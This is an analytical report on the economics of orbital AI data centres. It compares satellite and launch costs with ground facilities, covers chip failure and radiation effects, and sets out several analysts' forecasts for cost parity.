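Nishball and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimate that a cluster of 16 Nvidia B300 chips on the ground, drawing 30.5 kilowatts, costs $2.37 per chip per hour. Servers and networking account for $1.81 of that, the building for $0.36, and running costs, mostly electricity, for $0.21. A satellite would replace only the building and the running costs, which make up 24% of the total. Forethought puts the replaceable share at about a third. By these estimates, even if the satellite and its launch were free, moving to orbit would cut the cost of computing by at most about a third.

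The same cluster launched in 2026 would cost $8.64 per chip per hour. The satellite and its launch cost $3.1 million, eight times as much as the $382,000 ground building. SemiAnalysis also expects the satellite to last five years and the building 15, and assumes that investors want a higher return for the risk. Spare chips and interruptions from radiation widen the gap to $10.91 in orbit compared with $2.49 on the ground.

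Scaled up, those figures come to about $134 billion a gigawatt in orbit and $45 billion on the ground. Launch accounts for $52 billion of the orbital figure and satellite hardware for $49 billion, so the satellites alone would cost about four times as much as the buildings on the ground. Mass production should make the satellites much cheaper. The launch cost implies only 27 to 34 kilowatts per tonne, less than half of what SpaceX states for AI1.

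### Cost per gigawatt at different launch prices

The cost of an orbital gigawatt over five years has four parts:

**cost per gigawatt** = chips + satellites + launch + replacement

- **satellites** = mass × build price per kilogram
- **launch** = mass × launch price per kilogram
- **replacement** = 38% × (satellites + launch)

Forethought expects a satellite fleet to lose 38% of its chips over five years. A ground operator would also have to buy new chips, but could install them in the same building. In orbit, the power and cooling capacity for each dead chip goes to waste, so the added cost of chip failures applies to everything except the chips.

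The table uses Forethought's $25.6 billion for computing hardware and a mass of 20,000 tonnes per gigawatt, the safer planning figure for AI1. The build price of $500 a kilogram is an assumption, about a third of what SemiAnalysis's figures imply today. At that price, each AI1 would cost $1.5 million without its chips. The last column uses SpaceX's lighter figure of 14,300 tonnes per gigawatt. All costs are in billions of dollars.

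| Launch price per kg | Chips | Satellites | Launch | Replacement | Total | Total at 14,300 t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | 25.6 | 10.0 | 30.0 | 15.2 | 80.8 | 65.1 |
| $1,000 | 25.6 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 11.4 | 67.0 | 55.2 |
| $500 | 25.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 7.6 | 53.2 | 45.3 |
| $250 | 25.6 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 46.3 | 40.4 |
| $100 | 25.6 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 42.2 | 37.4 |
| $50 | 25.6 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 4.2 | 40.8 | 36.5 |

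Forethought's comparable cost estimates for data centers on the ground range from $36.8 billion to $42.5 billion. At SpaceX's mass figure, orbital compute costs the same as a grid-connected site once launch falls to about $108 a kilogram. At 20,000 tonnes, it costs more even with free launches, unless the satellites cost less than about $435 a kilogram to build. Every extra $100 a kilogram in launch price adds $2.0 to $2.8 billion a gigawatt. Launch price matters a great deal at today's levels, but below about $100 a kilogram SpaceX would save more by making cheaper satellites than by cutting launch costs further.

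Forethought's own totals are $48.2 billion at $250 a kilogram, $35.0 billion at $100 and $30.3 billion at $50. They fall faster than the ones in the table partly because Forethought also assumes equipment that is 17% lighter in the $100 case and 54% lighter in the $50 case. Van Berkel puts launch at only $2 billion a gigawatt, assuming $200 a kilogram and 10,000 tonnes, and calls that modest beside the $35 to $60 billion it costs to build on the ground. His launch figure is correct at that price, but he doesn't include the cost of the satellites.

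Turyshev turns the comparison into a test that any design can take:

**launch price + build price** ≤ ground facility cost per kilowatt ÷ satellite mass per kilowatt

He puts ground facilities at $10,000 to $40,000 a kilowatt, without chips. To match that, a satellite of 40 kilograms per kilowatt can cost at most $250 to $1,000 a kilogram, launch included. By SpaceX's figures, AI1 is much lighter, at 14.3 kilograms per kilowatt, so its limit is $700 to $2,800 a kilogram. Meeting these limits is a minimum condition, because the comparison leaves out communications and operations and doesn't account for the ground building outlasting three generations of satellites.

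### What a Starship launch might cost

Even today's launch price is uncertain. ARK Invest puts it at about $1,000 a kilogram (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Google is taking the data center race off-planet*). SemiAnalysis gives $1,400 to $1,800 for Falcon 9, and Turyshev's benchmark for a dedicated Falcon 9 works out at about $3,400.

For Starship, the main question is how many times each vehicle flies. Forethought assume that one costs $90 million to build, and divide that over its flights. They also assume a payload of 150 tonnes. The current version should carry about 100 tonnes to a low orbit and perhaps 50 to AI1's near-polar one, which raises the cost per kilogram:

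| | Cost per flight | Per kg at 150 t | Per kg at 100 t | Per kg at 50 t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent test flights | $100 million | $667 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Each vehicle flies 10 times | $14 million | $93 | $140 | $280 |
| Musk's target | $10 million | $67 | $100 | $200 |
| Each vehicle flies 25 times | $7.6 million | $51 | $76 | $152 |
| Each vehicle flies 50 times | $4.8 million | $32 | $48 | $96 |

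The test-flight estimate and Musk's target come from R&D World. It also reports that Musk has suggested a cost of $1 to $2 million per launch at very high flight rates. Forethought estimated that propellant and ground operations alone would cost about $2 million per launch, so $1 million looks out of reach.

Bret Johnsen, SpaceX's finance chief, is less ambitious. In an interview before the company listed its shares, he expected Starship to cut the cost per kilogram to a tenth of Falcon's once SpaceX is catching and quickly reusing the upper stage, probably within the next few years (张, *IPO前夜，SpaceX CFO详解“五位一体超级闭环”*). That would be roughly $100 to $180 a kilogram, consistent with each vehicle flying about ten times and carrying 100 tonnes per flight.

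SpaceX hasn't yet reused a ship. If ships were still flying only once in late 2028, each launch would cost about $41 million by Forethought's method, even with reused boosters. A stripped-down ship might carry 102 tonnes to the near-polar orbit, at a cost of about $400 a kilogram. With good progress on reuse, $250 a kilogram is a reasonable guess for 2028.

If launch costs $250 per kilogram and each gigawatt weighs 20,000 tonnes, an orbital gigawatt costs about $9 billion more than one on the grid. Putting 0.7 gigawatts a month in orbit would cost an extra $6 billion a month. For 4 gigawatts a month, the central estimate for AI data centres worldwide, the extra cost would be about $35 billion a month.

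The total cost is a bigger obstacle than the premium. Adding 0.7 gigawatts a month would cost about $390 billion a year, twice what analysts expect SpaceX's capital spending to be in fiscal 2028. In August, Cape Fear Advisors counted $430 billion of SpaceX projects that had already been announced.

### Why SpaceX might pay more for orbit

Orbital computing can be profitable long before it is as cheap as computing on the ground, because computing capacity rents for so much. In Shaun Maguire's model, each gigawatt earns about $40 billion a year. SpaceX's finance chief told investors in October that new computing capacity pays for itself in under a year at current rental rates, according to TechRadar. The satellites should last five years. At $40 billion a year, even a gigawatt launched in 2026, which SemiAnalysis estimates would cost $134 billion, would earn back its cost in a little over three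 years, before running costs and failures.

This is the best economic case for a fast ramp, and it supports Maguire's view that SpaceX can fund rapid growth from its own revenue. But chips are scarce, and each one earns the same rent on the ground, where it costs less to house. SpaceX therefore gives up profit on every chip it launches unless it has run out of powered buildings. Under its own plan, it will have more power and cooling in 2027 than its chips can use. Such high rents would also fall if supply caught up with demand.

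Johnsen argues that orbit will keep getting more competitive, since satellites get cheaper with volume while land, cooling and regulation get more expensive. Nishball and colleagues partly agree that costs on the ground will rise. They estimate $12 to $15 million a megawatt for grid-connected sites and $15 to $20 million for sites with their own generators, and more once developers have to pay for new equipment factories. But a rise from $12.5 million to $20 million a megawatt adds only about $2.5 billion a gigawatt to each five-year period, because the cost is spread over the building's 15-year life. That would offset $90 to $130 a kilogram of launch price, which helps orbit but is not decisive.

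SpaceX may also accept losses for strategic reasons. Forethought expect it to be the only provider of cheap heavy-lift launches for several years, and it could use that time to secure orbits and suppliers before rivals arrive. That would justify a large early programme, though hardly one costing hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

SpaceX's share-offering documents warn that some of the technologies orbital data centres need may not exist yet, according to R&D World. The prospectus also warns that Terafab may fail, that SpaceX might then have no other source of enough chips, and that the timeline for 100 gigawatts a year "may be difficult or impossible to determine". Lawyers write such warnings to protect a company from lawsuits, not to forecast failure. But Johnsen volunteered that his engineers object when he calls orbital computing a natural extension of Starlink, and tell him to make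 clear how much work remains.

### Google's objection

Google is testing technology for data centres in space, but the best-known objection to them comes from Amanda Peterson Corio, its global head of data centre energy. She told a conference in California that they could cost up to 100 times as much as those on Earth. "Let's explore all the terrestrial options before we go extraterrestrial," she said, as The Information reported. Corio also argued that the United States has enough power, and that the bottlenecks are permits and the studies utilities carry out before connecting a site.

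Travis Beals leads Project Suncatcher, Google's research programme on orbital computing. On the day its first satellite launched, he told NPR that he didn't expect orbital computing to become cheaper than computing on the ground within five years, that is, before October 2031. He wasn't predicting that it would become cheaper then.

The satellite, built with the imaging company Planet, has already run Google's Gemma 4 model. Google will spend about a year studying how its chips cope with radiation and temperature, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. None of this contradicts Corio, since a company can research a technology for the 2030s while building on the ground in the 2020s. Google's parent company, Alphabet, also owned about 6% of SpaceX at the end of 2025, so it has a financial interest in orbital computing's success.

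Corio's 100-fold figure came with no published calculation. It isn't clear whether the figure refers to construction, energy or the finished computing, or which year it applies to.

The short seller Jim Chanos read it as $5 trillion a gigawatt. That is 100 times $50 billion, a fair price for a complete ground data centre with its chips. But the chips don't cost 100 times as much in orbit. If they cost $25.6 billion, the satellites and launches would have to make up nearly all of the $5 trillion. That works out to $250,000 to $350,000 per kilogram of AI1, more than 100 times the per-kilogram launch price of a Falcon 9. Chanos's figure is also 37 times SemiAnalysis's estimate for a satellite launched in 2026, so it can't be right for a large fleet.

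Narrower readings don't make Corio's multiple plausible either. If she meant only the building, 100 times its $12.5 billion cost is still more than $60,000 a kilogram. If she meant energy, van Berkel's figure of $0.6 billion a year for a ground gigawatt comes to $3 billion over five years, and 100 times that is $300 billion, or at least $15,000 a kilogram.

The figure does fit experimental hardware. A hundred times the ground cost is about $5 million a kilowatt. Google's test satellite generates about 1 kilowatt, and a one-off spacecraft the size of a refrigerator could easily cost $5 million. Corio may therefore have been describing the current cost of computing in orbit, and "up to" makes the figure a maximum either way.

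TIKR, an investment research site, calculated that if orbital computing cost 100 times as much as computing on the ground and earned the same rent, SpaceX would need as long as a century to recover its investment, instead of under a year. At ten times the cost, it would need about a decade, twice as long as a satellite lasts. Orbital computing could therefore be worth building even if it cost more than computing on the ground, but it would have to cost well under ten times as much.

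### How much work a launched gigawatt does

A gigawatt of compute in orbit does less work over its life than a gigawatt on the ground, mainly because nobody can repair the hardware. Forethought estimates that about 9% of chips fail each year, based on a Meta cluster of 16,384 Nvidia chips that had 419 hardware failures in 54 days. At that rate, a fleet has 62% of its chips left after five years and averages about 80% over the period.

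SpaceX plans to test chips intensively before launch to remove weak ones, and doesn't expect to repair any in space. Musk considers modern chips reliable once they are past the period of early failures. If he is right, the loss could be much smaller, but no one has run thousands of AI chips in orbit for long enough to know.

Radiation also interrupts chips that still work. SemiAnalysis allows 5% of the time for this, and eclipses take about another 4% at 600 kilometres if the chips pause. Multiplying the three gives:

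**average output** = 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.96 = 0.73

Over five years, a launched gigawatt would deliver about as much work as 0.73 gigawatts that never failed or paused. Failures and pauses don't affect Musk's comparison of monthly additions, but they reduce the work that customers pay for.

Altitude greatly affects how long the chips last. In Google's tests, the memory beside the processor began to behave irregularly at 2,000 rad, although the chips had no permanent faults up to 15,000. Behind 10 millimetres of aluminium, a satellite at 550 kilometres would receive about 750 rad in five years. At 800 kilometres, Forethought estimates 1,000 to 2,000 rad a year behind the same shielding, so the memory would reach the 2,000 rad threshold within one or two years. AI1 will therefore need either thicker shielding or an orbit in the lower part of its planned range of 600 to 800 kilometres. Thicker shielding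 would add mass, making it harder to reach 70 kilowatts per tonne.

Particles also flip bits in memory. Error correction fixes nearly all of these errors, leaving 0.01 to 0.1 uncorrected errors per chip a year, or about one to seven a year on a satellite with 72 chips. If a model is answering questions, an operator can reload it after an error, so this is a minor problem for most uses.

Turyshev combines losses and lifetime in a single cost multiplier:

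**lifetime penalty** = λT ÷ (1 − e^(−λT))

Here λ is the share of satellites lost per year and T is the planned life in years. Losing 10% a year over five years raises the cost of the delivered computing by 27%, and losing 20% raises it by 58%. If computers on the ground also improve by 20% a year, the cost increase at the 10% loss rate rises to 93%. That figure overstates the disadvantage relative to the ground, because chips in buildings also go out of date, although the ground operator can keep using the building when new chips arrive.

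Robots could in principle repair the satellites. Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, calculates that robots servicing a 1-megawatt cluster with replaceable computing cartridges would carry out about 400 operations a year, most of them planned upgrades, and use about 6.6 tonnes of parts and supplies. At that rate, a gigawatt would need 6,600 tonnes a year. Replacing an entire gigawatt fleet of AI1s every five years would take only 2,900 to 4,000 tonnes a year, so SpaceX is probably right to discard satellites this light rather than repair them.

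### Which AI tasks suit orbit

The links between satellites almost entirely rule out some kinds of work, such as training large models, which requires thousands of racks to share their results after every step. Van Berkel compares 8,000 racks in a building with 8,000 satellites joined by lasers like Starlink's, which carry 100 gigabits a second. The satellite network can move 3,000 to 13,000 times less data from one half of the fleet to the other. He estimates that training would cost at least 100 times as much, though he calls that a rough indication. This estimate is unrelated to Corio's figure. Lasers a hundred times faster would help a lot, but there would still be long delays as data hops between satellites. He thinks even ten years is optimistic for training the largest models in orbit at a competitive cost.

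Inference, running a finished model to answer requests, is affected much less. Each request is separate, so a satellite can handle it alone if the model fits on board. Very large models now run on a few racks, and van Berkel thinks more efficient chips will soon let a single satellite run one. The distance to low orbit adds only a few milliseconds. According to Nishball and colleagues, relaying a request through several satellites can add 30 to 80 milliseconds each way, which is acceptable for a chatbot.

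Turyshev is more doubtful about serving users on Earth, because interactive services can need a lot of data from the ground. He calculates that a 100-kilowatt satellite could exchange at most 148 gigabytes for each kilowatt-hour of computing. Text needs far less. SemiAnalysis measured about 5,100 tokens a second from one B300 chip. At 4 bytes a token, 72 such chips would produce about 5 gigabytes of text an hour, or 0.04 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour. The limit therefore matters for video and for services that search large databases, but hardly for text.

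Orbit best suits tasks that start with data collected in space, such as sorting satellite images before sending them down. Doing this work in orbit reduces communication overall, but there is far too little of it to use gigawatts of computing capacity. Long calculations that need little data, such as simulations and rendering, also suit orbit. Of these markets, only inference is large enough to matter for Musk's forecast.

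### When analysts expect orbit to compete

SemiAnalysis has the most detailed cost forecast. It predicts that orbital compute will reach cost parity with terrestrial compute in the late 2030s in its headline, and about 2040 in its text. This base case assumes that launch, radiators and solar arrays become much cheaper, and that from 2032 satellites last ten years. By the early 2030s, orbital compute would cost only about 30% more than terrestrial, which could be close enough for the first large deployments. In SemiAnalysis's Elon Musk scenario, where ground construction peaks in 2028, orbital compute reaches near-parity by the early 2030s.

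Forethought is more optimistic about cost. It expects orbit to compete with present-day ground sites within three to five years of May 2026 if Starship stays on track, but doesn't expect it to hold a meaningful share of AI computing before 2030. In its slow scenario, about 4 gigawatts are launched during 2031. In the fast one, SpaceX reaches rapid reuse by 2027, makes more than 10,000 launches and has up to 100 gigawatts operating in orbit by the end of 2030.

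JPMorgan forecast that SpaceX will turn to orbital computing after 2029, assuming the company would have 9 gigawatts on the ground by then. SpaceX now plans to pass 9 gigawatts in 2027, so that assumption is out of date.

Jeff Pu of GF Securities gives the closest outside estimate to Musk's, with SpaceX's orbital capacity reaching 5 gigawatts by 2028. Musk's June schedule implies about 4.4 gigawatts launched during that year. EconoTimes' *Jeff Pu's 5 GW SpaceX Orbital AI Forecast Exceeds Rack Calculations* (2026) points out that Pu's own figures, 10,000 racks at their stated average power, give only 2.8 gigawatts. Launching even that much would take 400 Starship flights on SpaceX's published figures.

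Traders on the prediction market Kalshi were far more sceptical in August, giving a 1-megawatt orbital data centre a 15% chance of operating before January 2029 and a 39% chance before 2035, according to Benzinga. Seven AI1 satellites would supply that much power, so the low odds may partly reflect doubt about whether separate satellites would count as one data centre.

| Who | Estimate made | Orbit as cheap as the ground | Large-scale deployment |
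|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | January to October 2026 | 2028 to early 2029 | Monthly additions ahead of the ground around the end of 2028 |
| Jeff Pu, in EconoTimes | November 2026 | No date | 5 GW by 2028 |
| JPMorgan, in Benzinga | August 2026 | No date | After 2029 |
| Forethought | May 2026 | 2029 to 2031, if Starship stays on track | 2030s |
| Nishball and colleagues, Musk scenario | June 2026 | Nearly, by the early 2030s | Once ground additions fall after 2028 |
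| Nishball and colleagues, base case | June 2026 | Late 2030s to about 2040 | Possibly from about 2030 |
| Travis Beals, Google | October 2026 | Not before October 2031 | No date |
| Amanda Peterson Corio, Google | Autumn 2026 | No date; up to 100 times the cost | No date |
| Turyshev | May 2026 | No date; needs $250 to $1,000 per kg for launch and satellite together | No date |
| Van Berkel | July 2026 | No date for inference; more than ten years for training | No date |
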